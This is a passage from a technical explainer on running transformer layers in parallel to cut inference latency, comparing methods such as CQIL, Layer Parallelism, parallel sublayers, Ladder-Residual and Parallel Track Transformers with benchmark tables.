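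Under tensor parallelism, each GPU has only part of a sublayer's result. The GPUs combine the parts with an *all-reduce*, in which every GPU contributes a vector and receives the sum. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) describes this as a dominant communication operation in the most common design, which has one all-reduce after the attention sublayer and one after the feed-forward sublayer of every layer. A model with L layers therefore has 2L points at which the GPUs must wait for one another. *Parallel Track Transformers* (2026) notes that this waiting can become the bottleneck as models get deeper and larger.

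For a small model, the waiting can add more time than the extra GPU saves. In measurements from *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), one set-up took 45.1 milliseconds per token on a single GPU and about 54 to 55 milliseconds on two. In a larger set-up, tensor parallelism on two GPUs cut latency by 27%, to 89.2 milliseconds.

In CQIL, each GPU runs one whole layer of the group, while the unpaired layers at the start and end of the model run on one GPU and leave the others idle. Layer Parallelism uses tensor parallelism for the unpaired layers but, for a pair, gives each GPU all the attention heads of one layer instead of half the heads of both. The all-reduce, which normally adds up partial results from one layer, then adds up complete results from two. A pair therefore needs two all-reduces instead of four. With four GPUs, each layer could run on two, and each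 all-reduce would still combine the results of both layers, but Calvo González and colleagues used only two GPUs in their experiments.

The two layers in a pair can't share normalisation weights, because each learned a scale for its own input. Layer Parallelism needs at least one GPU per layer in the pair, so each GPU stores the normalisation weights of the layer it runs. Both layers receive the same stream but scale it differently before processing it.

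### Choosing the first and last layers

Zou and colleagues varied where the window of paired layers in LLaMA 7B started and ended. The table compares the times they measured with the prediction that K pairs should save K/32 of the time, since each pair replaces two of the model's 32 steps with one.

| Layers paired | Predicted time saved | Measured time saved | Average score (original 65.0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
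| 9 to 30 | 34.4% | 32.4% | 60.6 |
| 11 to 30 | 31.3% | 30.3% | 62.0 |
| 13 to 30 | 28.1% | 27.0% | 63.2 |
| 15 to 30 | 25.0% | 23.4% | 63.7 |
| 17 to 30 | 21.9% | 21.0% | 63.9 |
| 13 to 24 | 18.8% | 18.0% | 63.4 |
| 13 to 28 | 25.0% | 23.9% | 63.3 |
| 13 to 32 | 31.3% | 26.9% | 62.8 |

Pairing late layers lowers the score least. Moving the end of the window from layer 24 to layer 30 saved nine more percentage points of time and lowered the score by only 0.2. Moving the start back from layer 13 to layer 9 saved about five points of time but lowered the score by 2.6. The damage per pair rises quickly as the window approaches the start of the model. This fits the test in which Zou and colleagues gave one layer at a time an earlier layer's input. Giving layer 2 the input of layer 1 raised perplexity from about 6 to 868. That test would have been too optimistic as a guide to the starting layer,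 though, because it showed almost no damage from layer 5 onwards, while pairing from layer 9 lowered the score by 4.4 points.

In the last row, pairing layers 31 and 32 was predicted to save another 3% of the time, but the measured saving didn't rise. This may be a measurement error or a misprint. Either way, the score fell, so those two layers are better left unpaired.

For each number of layers to pair in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, Calvo González and colleagues chose the window with the lowest perplexity. For Qwen3 they simply stopped pairing at the fourth-last layer. An engineer with a new model could also end the window there, then move its start back two layers at a time until accuracy on the intended task falls too far.

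### Pairs, threes and fours

A group of p layers takes one step instead of p, so K groups save K(p − 1) steps. Zou and colleagues' results for three sizes of LLaMA are close to this prediction. They measured latency on Nvidia A100 GPUs, compared it with that of the unmodified model on a single GPU, and averaged the savings over batches of 1 to 256 requests. The table shows scores after light fine-tuning.

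| Model | Group size and layers | Predicted time saved | Measured time saved | Average score | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B (32 layers) | unmodified | – | – | 65.0 | 35.1 |
| 7B | 2, layers 13 to 30 | 28.1% | 27.0% | 63.2 | 32.9 |
| 7B | 4, layers 15 to 30 | 37.5% | 36.0% | 61.5 | 33.2 |
| 13B (40 layers) | unmodified | – | – | 67.8 | 46.7 |
| 13B | 2, layers 11 to 38 | 35.0% | 34.0% | 65.0 | 40.7 |
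| 13B | 4, layers 15 to 38 | 45.0% | 43.2% | 65.4 | 43.1 |
| 33B (60 layers) | unmodified | – | – | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| 33B | 2, layers 11 to 58 | 40.0% | 38.6% | 69.2 | 50.5 |
| 33B | 4, layers 19 to 58 | 50.0% | 48.3% | 69.3 | 52.0 |

The measured savings are only one or two points below the predictions, so sending data between GPUs took little time on this machine. The loss of accuracy varies by benchmark. With its layers in groups of four, LLaMA 33B lost 2.4 points on average, but 6.2 points on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. That is about a fifth of its margin over guessing. Its score on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell by only 0.6 points.

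In the two larger models, groups of four did as well as pairs or slightly better. Zou and colleagues attribute this to starting at a later layer, which leaves more of the sensitive early layers unchanged. LLaMA 7B gives a cleaner comparison because both group sizes were tested over layers 15 to 30. Pairs scored 63.7 and saved 23.4% of the time, while groups of four scored 61.5 and saved 36.0%. Larger groups therefore hurt performance more over the same layers, as Calvo González and colleagues also found with groups of three.

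But pairs are not always the best way to reach a given time saving. Pairing layers 9 to 30 of LLaMA 7B saved 32.4% and scored 60.6, while running layers 15 to 30 in groups of four saved more time and scored higher. With enough GPUs, it can be better to run the late layers in larger groups than to extend the pairing to early layers.

However, the method uses the extra GPUs inefficiently. Pairing 18 layers of LLaMA 7B cuts the time per token to 73% of the original but occupies two GPUs, so each token takes 1.46 times as much GPU time. LLaMA 33B in groups of four takes 2.07 times as much. Part of the waste occurs because only one GPU works during the unpaired layers. Zou and colleagues suggest splitting those layers over the GPUs with tensor parallelism, but they didn't build this. They also note that the number of arithmetic operations stays the same, so the method saves no electricity.

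### How much fine-tuning recovers

Zou and colleagues fine-tuned their models with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. They used about half a billion tokens of text similar to LLaMA's original training data. Running LLaMA 33B's layers in groups of four lowered its average score from 71.7 to 65.2, and fine-tuning raised it to 69.3. The recovery was larger on some tasks. With layers in groups of four, LLaMA 7B scored 44.7% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing. After fine-tuning it scored 72.6%, close to the original model's 75.1%.

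Calvo González and colleagues paired 18 layers of Qwen3 4B, reducing its effective depth from 36 to 27, and then fine-tuned only the paired layers on ordinary text.

| Qwen3 4B | MMLU | ARC Challenge (science questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 70.1% | 58.9% |
| Paired, no fine-tuning | 44.1% | 44.5% |
| Paired, 1,024 steps | 60.6% | 49.3% |
| Paired, 4,096 steps | 62.0% | 51.0% |
| Paired, 8,192 steps | 61.3% | 51.6% |

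Most of the recovery came in the first thousand steps, and the last four thousand added almost nothing. The model regained about two thirds of what it had lost on MMLU and half of what it had lost on ARC Challenge. Calvo González and colleagues say that limited computing resources kept them from trying more training or better methods. The first version of their paper reported a fuller recovery for Llama 3.2 3B, whose MMLU score rose from 83.6% to 94.4% of the unmodified model's score.

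Neither team appears to have given the unmodified model the same fine-tuning for comparison. This omission probably matters less here than in Garcia's pruning tests on Wikipedia text, because both teams trained on general text and tested on something else. It could still shift the results by a point or so in either direction.

### Accuracy falls suddenly

Without fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B keeps its accuracy when a few pairs of layers run in parallel, but loses it quickly as more pairs are added. The table shows what share of its accuracy above chance the model kept, using results from the May 2025 version of Calvo González and colleagues' paper.

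| Effective depth | Layers paired | MMLU | Margin over guessing kept | Fastest possible speed if time follows depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 (unmodified) | 0 | 45.8% | 100% | 1.00× |
| 25 | 14 | 45.3% | 98% | 1.28× |
| 24 | 16 | 40.8% | 76% | 1.33× |
| 23 | 18 | 35.2% | 49% | 1.39× |

The eighth and ninth pairs each remove one more step, and together they eliminate half of the knowledge the model showed on this test. The average over seven benchmarks reflects little of this loss, because it fell only from 65.2% to 63.9% at depth 25 and to 62.5% at depth 24.

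Perplexity is useful for choosing between windows of the same width, but it doesn't show how wide the window can be. Pairing layers 4 to 29 cut the effective depth to 19 and raised perplexity only to 9.1, yet the model was already failing on the benchmarks at depth 23.

Calvo González and colleagues report that accuracy drops suddenly after pairing saves 5 steps in Llama 3.2 3B, 7 in Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 4B, and 9 in Qwen3 14B. They infer that larger models tolerate pairing better and that commercial models would tolerate it too. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the larger models are also deeper. The limits for Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 2 7B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 14B are 18%, 22%, 19% and 23% of total depth, respectively. Qwen3 14B's share is only slightly higher than that of Llama 2 7B, which is half its size. As a rough rule, pairing can remove about a fifth of the steps in any of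 the four models before accuracy collapses.

Some abilities are lost well before that. When the depth of Qwen3 4B was reduced from 36 to 30, its MMLU score fell only from 70.2% to 67.5%, but its average over nine benchmarks fell from 63.7% to 55.5%. About two thirds of that drop in the average came from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Qwen3 14B's scores fell less with the same number of pairs, from 78.8% to 77.4% on MMLU and from 68.8% to 66.3% on average.

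### How much faster the model runs

Calvo González and colleagues give different speed-ups in different places:

- The published 2026 version, in the abstract, reports that Calvo González and colleagues got 1.19 times the throughput on Llama 2 7B for a 1.5% loss in average accuracy.
- The abstract of the May 2025 version gives a range of 1.05 to 1.20 times, with 95% to 99% of the original accuracy.
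- The body of the May 2025 version reports an average speed-up of 1.29 times for Llama 2 7B at an effective depth of 25.

The 1.29 figure is for generating a single token after the model has processed a long text. Throughput 1.19 times as high means each answer takes about 16% less time. In the May 2025 table, a loss of about 1.5% corresponds to an effective depth of 25 or 26, depending on whether the 1.5% means percentage points or a share of the original score.

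All of these speed-ups are relative to a model that already runs on two GPUs with tensor parallelism, whereas Zou and colleagues' savings are relative to one GPU. Their 27% saving for LLaMA 7B is equivalent to a 1.37-times speed-up, but because the baselines differ, it isn't evidence that CQIL is the faster method.

In the single-token test, the speed-up follows the effective depth almost exactly:

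| Model | Effective depth | Speed-up predicted from depth | Measured speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 25 of 32 | 1.28× | 1.29× |
| Llama 2 7B | 23 of 32 | 1.39× | 1.38× |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23 of 28 | 1.22× | 1.22× |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 of 28 | 1.40× | 1.35× |

This is odd, because Layer Parallelism gives each GPU the same amount of arithmetic as tensor parallelism does. Each GPU computes one whole layer instead of half of each of two layers, so only synchronisation time should fall. When Calvo González and colleagues profiled two layers of Llama 3.2 3B, synchronisation time fell as expected, from 100.8 to 50.7 milliseconds, while computation time barely changed, from 217.0 to 208.7. The pair ran 1.23 times as fast. If every pair gained that much, pairing 14 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B would make the whole model only 1.09 times as fast.

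The workload probably explains the difference. The profile shows about 160 milliseconds per layer, far longer than a small model needs to generate one token, so it must come from a much heavier job. When the model generates one token for one user, each layer has little to compute, and fixed overhead, such as starting each operation and waiting for the other GPU, may take most of the time. Merging two layers into one round halves that overhead, and the pair takes about as long as a single layer. With a long prompt or many requests at once, computation takes most of the time and the benefit shrinks. Calvo González and colleagues ran their tests on one request at a time unless they stated otherwise, so the speedup should be less than 1.29 times in a busy service that groups requests into batches.

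Zou and colleagues compared CQIL with tensor parallelism on LLaMA 13B, using up to four GPUs. Tensor parallelism gave little speed-up for small batches, while CQIL's time saving was about the same at every batch size. Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, which they used for tensor parallelism, includes other optimisations, so they measured each method's saving against its own single-GPU speed. The comparison therefore shows which method benefits more from extra GPUs, but not which has the shorter response time.

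### When another method is cheaper

Removing a layer and pairing two layers both cut the effective depth by one. Calvo González and colleagues found that removal raised perplexity more than pairing did, but removal also cuts memory use and computation and needs no extra GPU. Zou and colleagues tested removal on Qwen-7B, an earlier Alibaba model, and fine-tuned all versions the same way. Removing up to about eight layers hardly changed the MMLU score, but scores on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell steadily, so checking only MMLU makes removal look safer than it is.

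A smaller model is the simplest alternative. Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B, which another team made by cutting down Llama 2 7B and training it further, took 55% less time than LLaMA 7B on a single GPU and scored 58.8 on average. Running LLaMA 7B's layers in parallel groups of four saved 36% and scored 61.5, but used four GPUs. For many uses, the extra 2.7 points won't justify three more GPUs and a slower answer, though this depends on the task.

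The two methods can also be combined. Pairing layers 13 to 30 of the 2.7B model brought the total saving to 66% and lowered the score to 57.4. Pairing cut the 2.7B model's own response time by 24%, less than the 28% expected from its depth. For Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, it saved 16%, compared with an expected 21%. Small layers finish quickly, so passing data between GPUs takes up a larger share of the time.

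Zou and colleagues also tried running the attention and feed-forward sublayers of each layer in parallel, in layers 13 to 30 of LLaMA 7B. This scored 63.7, slightly better than pairing consecutive layers over the same range. They didn't pursue it because the two sublayers take different amounts of time, so one GPU would often wait for the other. They suggest it for personal computers, where a slow processor could take the lighter job.

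Pairing makes more sense for models that need several GPUs anyway. Topcu and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 405B takes about 405 GB even at one byte per parameter, more than a single server GPU such as Nvidia's H200 can hold. An operator who already splits such a model over many GPUs would need no extra hardware, and Layer Parallelism would remove some of the waiting. But the largest model either team tested was LLaMA 33B, so the accuracy of Layer Parallelism at 405B is unknown.

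### Later work and serving software

Calvo González and colleagues say that no theory predicts the best grouping. *FFN Fusion* (2025) takes a step towards one. Its main method removes the attention from some layers and fuses their feed-forward sublayers, but it also tests whole layers in parallel. For that test, an algorithm picks runs of four consecutive layers and avoids runs that contain strongly dependent pairs. Measured dependence is a better basis for grouping than position alone, because Patrawala and colleagues found that many layers correct their immediate neighbour's output.

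*FFN Fusion* does not test how fast whole layers run in parallel. Its experiments used Hugging Face Transformers, a flexible research library, because in March 2025 vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, two widely used programs for serving models, had no built-in way to run whole layers side by side. Zou and colleagues also built CQIL on the Hugging Face library. Pairing still appears to be confined to research code, and an engineer who wants to use it in production will probably have to write the GPU communication by hand.

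In *speculative decoding*, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them together, keeping those it accepts. *Cannot Wait to Verify* (November 2026) avoids the accuracy problem by running layers in parallel only in the draft model. It runs a window of upcoming layers on the same input, which is the normal input for the first layer and an approximation for the rest. It then measures how far each layer changes the direction of the stream and looks for the first layer that changes it too much. This test will miss some errors, since a layer can depend on its neighbour without changing the stream's direction much. But a wrong draft token only wastes time, because the large model rejects it before the user sees it.

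## Training a model with parallelism built in

Running the layers of a frozen model in parallel pairs reduces accuracy because the second layer in each pair learned to use the first layer's update, which it no longer receives before it runs. A developer training a new model can use the parallel arrangement from the start, so that no part of the model learns to depend on a missing update.

### Attention and feed-forward side by side

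The oldest widely used design of this kind runs the two sublayers of each layer at the same time. With A for attention and F for the feed-forward sublayer, each including its normalisation, the layer outputs

y = x + A(x) + F(x)

and a standard layer outputs x + A(x) + F(x + A(x)). The parallel version gives up the interaction term F(x + A(x)) − F(x), which is the feed-forward sublayer's response to what attention has just brought in from other tokens. The next layer reads the full sum, so this information still reaches a feed-forward sublayer, but one layer later. All the interaction terms between layers remain.

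The design saves time in two ways. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU can add its partial results from both sublayers before sending anything, so a layer needs one all-reduce instead of two. The GPU can also combine matrix multiplications. Attention begins by multiplying its normalised input by three matrices (query, key and value), and the feed-forward sublayer in Llama-style models begins with two more (gate and up). If all five are applied to the same vector, the GPU can stack them into one large matrix, multiply once and split the result.

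GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released in 2021, uses this design. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe a larger model, with 44 layers, that also uses it. They report that the design raised throughput by 15% in the software behind GPT-J. They also report that its loss curves were comparable to those of the sequential design early in training, though this is weak evidence about the quality of the finished model.

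GPT-NeoX-20B was meant to differ from GPT-J only in scale and training. Because of a coding oversight, its two sublayers each have their own normalisation, whereas GPT-J's share one. The team noticed too late to restart, but small follow-up experiments showed no difference in performance. This is probably because both normalisations subtract the same mean and divide by the same standard deviation, so they differ only in their learned scale and shift. The matrices that follow can absorb the scale, and their added constants can absorb the shift, so a model with two normalisations can't compute anything that a model with one couldn't. For the same reason, an engineer could still fuse the matrices after training.

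Google used parallel sublayers in PaLM, a 2022 model with more than 500 billion parameters. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) notes that the PaLM and GPT-NeoX papers both report worse performance from this design in models below 6 billion parameters. The Pythia models, an open suite ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all use parallel sublayers. To the team's surprise, they performed about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size. But OPT differs from Pythia in its training data and several other respects, which could hide a small penalty from parallel sublayers.

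In *Ladder-Residual*, Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison by training standard and parallel models of the same size on the same 100 billion tokens. The parallel model's perplexity was 2% higher at 1.2 billion parameters and 3% higher at 3.5 billion, and its average benchmark accuracy was about one point lower at both sizes. The penalty is small, but it doesn't shrink between these two sizes. Neither model is large enough to test whether it disappears above 6 billion parameters.

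Parallel sublayers never became universal. Meta's Llama 3, which Zhang and colleagues chose as their baseline because it is among the most widely used designs, runs attention before the feed-forward sublayer. One plausible reason to keep that order is that running the sublayers in parallel slightly reduces quality. Another is that the parallel design removes only half of the waiting between GPUs, while some newer designs remove more.

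### Why Pythia may tolerate reordering less

Parallel sublayers might also explain an odd result from the frozen-model tests. Sun and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B tolerated changes in layer order less well than Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They describe Pythia as having the architecture of OPT-6.7B, and Biderman and colleagues' table of models lists OPT-6.7B as equivalent. But Biderman and colleagues also write that Pythia's sublayers run in parallel, and they treat OPT as a model without this feature.

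In a standard layer, the feed-forward sublayer reads the attention output of its own layer, so moving the whole layer preserves that dependency. Pythia's feed-forward sublayers can read attention outputs only from earlier layers, so changing the order of the layers can break the dependency. Garcia's measurements fit this explanation. The later middle layers of Pythia-410M could magnify a small change in their input several times more than those of GPT-2-Medium, which runs its sublayers in sequence.

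Other differences could produce the same result. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, far fewer than Llama 2, and has a different kind of feed-forward sublayer. Too little training looks like a weak explanation, since Tao and colleagues found that Pythia-160M became more sensitive to skipped layers during training. Pythia does have a uniform middle. When Sun and colleagues compared the residual stream after different layers, even the 70-million-parameter version had distinct groups of beginning, middle and ending layers.

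The parallel sublayers are a plausible explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it. Zhang and colleagues' standard and parallel models would suit a shuffling test because they have the same size and training data. A simpler test would use only a standard model and shuffle units each made of one layer's feed-forward sublayer and the next layer's attention sublayer. This breaks the link from attention to the feed-forward sublayer of the same layer, much as a shuffle does in Pythia. If the explanation is right, the model should do clearly worse than when whole layers are shuffled.

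### Hiding the communication between GPUs

Zhang and colleagues' own design, Ladder-Residual, gives every sublayer slightly old input. Counting sublayers instead of layers, and writing hᵢ for the i-th one, the stream becomes

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + hᵢ₊₁(xᵢ₋₁).

Each sublayer's update is still added in full to the residual stream, but the next sublayer's input doesn't include it. A feed-forward sublayer runs without its own layer's attention output, as it does with parallel sublayers, and an attention sublayer runs without the previous layer's feed-forward output. The GPUs can therefore combine the results of one sublayer while they compute the next. The number of all-reduces stays the same, but much of their time overlaps with computation. This matters because communication takes 38% of the response time when a standard 70-billion-parameter model runs on eight GPUs with four requests at a time.

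The table compares the designs. The speeds are for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, handling one request. The accuracies are averages over six benchmarks for the smaller models that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch.

| Design | Extra tokens per second, fast GPU links | Extra tokens per second, slow links | Accuracy, 1.2B | Accuracy, 3.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
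| Standard | – | – | 60.0 | 64.1 |
| Parallel sublayers | 22% | 40% | 58.8 | 63.0 |
| Ladder-Residual | 31% | 60% | 58.9 | 62.9 |
| No communication at all (upper bound) | 43% | 111% | – | – |

Ladder-Residual was faster overall at about the same accuracy, but not in every phase. With slow links, it cut the time to process the prompt by 7%, while parallel sublayers cut it by 15%. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that their design is faster in both phases. The speed-up also shrinks as the GPUs get busier, from 1.31 times for one request to 1.16 times for 64 at once, according to the poster that accompanies their paper.

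A developer could use the saved time to run a bigger model. A Ladder model with 4.5 billion parameters scored 64.2, about the same as the standard 3.5-billion model, but had 3% lower perplexity and generated tokens 28% faster. The Ladder model needs more memory and more arithmetic per token, so the comparison overstates the design's advantage if memory or electricity is the main constraint.

### Letting each GPU run its own small transformer

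Apple engineers went further in *Parallel Track Transformers*. They divide the model into eight narrow transformers, called tracks, and give each GPU one track. Each track runs several layers without exchanging data with the others. Then an all-reduce combines their streams, and all eight continue from the result. If the tracks synchronise every D layers, a model with L layers needs L/D all-reduces instead of 2L, which is one sixteenth as many when D = 8.

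Within a block of D layers, the design drops every interaction between layers on different tracks and keeps every interaction within a track. Training mostly made up for this, but not at every size:

| Model and test | Standard | D = 2 | D = 4 | D = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6B, MMLU | 56.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% | 36.0% |
| 6B, GSM8K | 31.7% | 34.6% | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| 13B, MMLU | 58.3% | 57.6% | 58.2% | 57.1% |
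| 30B, MMLU | 63.0% | 64.6% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| 30B, GSM8K | 52.3% | 54.8% | 53.8% | 48.8% |

The 6-billion model lost most of its margin over guessing on MMLU at D = 8, even though it was trained on twice as many tokens as the larger models. Its scores on several commonsense tests hardly changed. One possible cause is that each of its tracks has only four attention heads, compared with eight in the 30-billion model, so a single track may be too small to do much. The larger models' scores vary by a few points with no clear trend, and the drop is probably small.

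On eight H100 GPUs, the 30-billion-parameter model took 15% to 30% less time than the standard model to produce its first token and 2% to 12% less for each later one. Throughput rose by up to 32% for long prompts with short answers, but for short prompts with answers of 4,096 tokens, one set-up with D = 8 was 7% slower than the standard model. Apple's 2025 models for its own servers combine tracks with mixture-of-experts layers.

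### Reading the results of earlier tokens

Two other designs still let late layers use early layers' outputs, but only those for earlier tokens. *StagFormer* (Cutler, Kandoor and colleagues, 2025) splits the model's stack into a lower and an upper half that run at the same time. Both halves start from the newest token's embedding. The upper half has extra attention sublayers that read the lower half's finished outputs for every token before the newest.

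Cutler and colleagues trained a StagFormer with two halves of 18 layers and compared it with a standard 36-layer model of nearly the same size. The StagFormer had slightly lower perplexity (3.76 versus 3.78) and a higher average over seven benchmarks (47.0 versus 45.0). More than half of the benchmark gain came from SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test. Staggering probably lowers quality somewhat, but the extra attention sublayers make up for it.

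The speed is less certain because Cutler and colleagues timed a simulation on twice as many chips as the baseline and ignored the time to send data between the halves, which they expect to be small. At best, the time spent in the layers would halve. The extra attention raises the memory for stored keys and values by 50%.

*Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, ByteDance, 2025) applies a similar shift to a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. Normally the second loop can't start until the first finishes. In this design, the second loop takes the newest token's embedding plus the first loop's output for the previous token, and the third loop does the same with the second loop's output. Those earlier outputs are already available, so all the loops can run in one batch.

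Unlike pairing, this works on a single GPU. All the loops use the same weights, so the GPU reads them once and applies them to several vectors. When memory speed is the limit, the extra arithmetic adds almost no time.

Each loop would still need its own store of attention keys and values. Wu and colleagues avoid most of that storage by having later loops read the first loop's store, plus a small one of their own that covers the latest 64 tokens. They tested each step with four requests at a time on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 680 million of its 13 billion parameters for each token.

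| Version | Average score | Time per token | Stored keys and values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One loop | 34.7 | 4.8 ms | 280 MB |
| Two loops in sequence | 39.7 | 9.4 ms | 560 MB |
| Two loops in parallel | 39.6 | 5.9 ms | 560 MB |
| The same, with a shared store | 36.2 | 4.8 ms | 280 MB |
| The same, plus the 64-token store | 39.7 | 4.9 ms | 284 MB |
| Three loops, same design | 40.8 | 5.0 ms | 287 MB |

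Running the loops in parallel kept nearly all of the gain from looping, which is strong evidence that the second loop doesn't need the first loop's result for the same token. The time advantage remained with 64 requests at once, when the two-loop version took 11.3 milliseconds per token and the original model took 10.9. Compared with a larger standard model, a two-loop model with two thirds as many layers had slightly higher average accuracy and about 30% lower latency, but it scored 43.5 on a competition maths test where the larger model scored 48.6.

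Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, offer a general reason why computation at earlier tokens can replace depth. If consecutive tokens belong to the same problem, a model can continue at one token the work it began at the previous one. They compared models trained to carry their final state from each token to the next with models that don't, keeping the amount of arithmetic per step about the same. A model could run several blocks in parallel at each level instead of stacking more layers. The models that carried a state did best with two to four levels, while those without it benefited from more.

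The models add up the outputs of the parallel blocks and divide the sum by the square root of the number of blocks, a compromise between summing and averaging. With four blocks, this gives half the sum, while averaging would give a quarter. The result is suggestive for language models, but those were trained on only about a billion tokens. Carrying a state also slows training, because the model can no longer process all the tokens of a text at once.

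### Training for any order

In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to tolerate changes in layer order. They had in mind a network spread over many small devices, some of which might fail or respond out of turn. They took two pretrained image-recognition transformers and continued training them, shuffling all the layers, including the first and last, into a new random order for every batch. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing among 1,000 classes scores 0.1%.

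| Model | Ordinary training, original order | Ordinary training, random order | LayerShuffle, original order | LayerShuffle, random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.6% | 0.1% | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| DeiT-B | 81.2% | 0.1% | 76.6% | 66.6% |

Training therefore turned a model that had failed completely into one that worked, but accuracy dropped by 15 to 20 points in random order and by five to seven points in the original order. The drop was much larger on CIFAR-100, a smaller image set, where the first model fell from 89.6% to 64.4% even in its original order. Some of the drop may come from shuffling the fragile first and last layers, which the frozen-model tests usually leave alone.

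The layers seem to have learned to detect their position. Giving each layer its position raised the first model's accuracy in random order by less than a point and slightly lowered the second's. Freiberger and colleagues also found that a layer tended to write larger updates near its original position and smaller ones elsewhere. Displaced layers in a shuffled model would then contribute less, which may partly explain its lower accuracy.

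This suggests that training a model to run its layers in any order wouldn't prepare it to run them in parallel. In a parallel block, every layer reads the same input, which resembles the input at one particular position. Layers that belong at other positions would probably contribute less, although Freiberger and colleagues tested only layers that run in sequence.

### The same change with and without retraining

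Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between a frozen model and an adapted one. They converted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to Ladder-Residual, changing only the upper half of its 32 layers because changing the lower layers destroyed knowledge that was hard to recover without large-scale retraining. They tested the converted model with its original weights and again after training it for two passes through 3 billion tokens of instruction data. In the table, HumanEval+ is a programming test, and the average covers nine benchmarks.

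| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 68.1 | 85.0 | 60.4 | 56.1 |
| 16 layers converted, frozen | 63.2 | 10.5 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| 16 layers converted, retrained | 67.3 | 86.8 | 60.5 | 57.6 |
| 20 layers converted, retrained | 62.3 | 76.2 | 48.8 | 53.9 |

The frozen model kept most of its knowledge but lost nearly all of its ability to solve maths word problems. Retraining restored that ability with very little data by the standards of language-model training, so the ability was probably still in the weights rather than learned again from scratch. The layers probably only had to adjust to input that lacked the latest update. The 16-layer version also ran 21% faster than the original on eight GPUs.

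Zhang and colleagues didn't give the unmodified model the same extra training, which might have improved it too. After retraining, the converted model scored 59.8 on a test of following instructions, compared with 52.6 for the unmodified model. This difference probably comes more from the training data than from the new design. The final scores therefore make the conversion look slightly better than it is, but this bias can't account for a rise from 10.5 to 86.8.

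Retraining also had limits. Converting 20 layers instead of 16 lowered the score by nearly eleven points on GSM8K and twelve on the programming test, even after the same training. When Calvo González and colleagues paired the layers of Qwen3 4B, fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss. A model trained with a parallel arrangement from the start has more time to adapt, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests it ended up about one point behind.

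A frozen model keeps its original weights, so an operator can run its layers in parallel pairs for easy requests and in the normal order for hard ones. A model that has adapted to missing updates may do worse when the normal order restores them.

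## Replacing many middle layers with one layer applied repeatedly

Single-layer repeat uses only one layer in the window, whereas shuffling, reversing and pairing use every layer, so it tests whether the layers need different weights. Sun and colleagues gave every layer in a window of Llama 2 7B the weights of layer 16, the centre layer. For example, a window of layers 14 to 18 became five consecutive runs of layer 16. In BERT-Large they used layer 12.

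Replacing a window of middle layers with one layer applied repeatedly performed worst of all the variants tested in both models. As the window widened, performance fell quickly to the level of guessing. Repeating one layer was also much worse than skipping the window, even though it does as much computation as the original model and skipping does none in the window.

### Why repeating a layer does more harm than skipping

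Repeating one layer throughout a window does worse than skipping the window, even though skipping loses the work of every layer in it, so the extra copies must do harm. Sun and colleagues examined the effect on the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, using a five-layer window. When they skipped the window, the similarities between the streams after different layers followed the same pattern as in the full model. When they repeated layer 16, the streams became less similar to one another and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. They concluded that repetition pushes the stream out of the representation space that the middle layers share.

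A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the M layers of a window write updates of length 1 in unrelated directions, and that each layer writes the same update every time it runs. Single-layer repeat adds the centre layer's update M − 1 extra times and leaves out the other M − 1 updates. Its squared error is (M − 1)² + (M − 1) = M(M − 1), while skipping the window has a squared error of M. The table gives the resulting distance from the normal stream.

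| Layers in the window | Skip all of them | Run only the centre layer, once | Run the centre layer in every slot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| 15 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 14.5 |

Skipping the middle layers leaves out their updates to the residual stream, whereas repeating one layer adds too much in a single direction. Later layers read a normalised copy of the stream, so a very large component in one direction shrinks the other components they use.

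A real layer's update changes as the stream changes. If a layer responds to its own output by writing more of the same, it will overshoot further, like the toy layer that adds 10% of whatever it reads. A layer that writes less once its output is present would settle, but the drift suggests that layer 16 doesn't do so within five runs. Part of the reason may be the corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers in many recent models. If layer 17 normally removes part of what layer 16 writes, that correction is missing from a window that contains only copies of layer 16.

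The drift could still accompany the damage without causing it. To check, an experimenter could run layer 16 five times and divide each update by five. If overshoot is the cause, this version should do about as well as skipping.

### Running a block of layers a second time

Some recent work reports that repeating layers improves frozen models. This doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' result, because the operation is different. The model keeps all its layers and runs one block of several consecutive layers twice before continuing.

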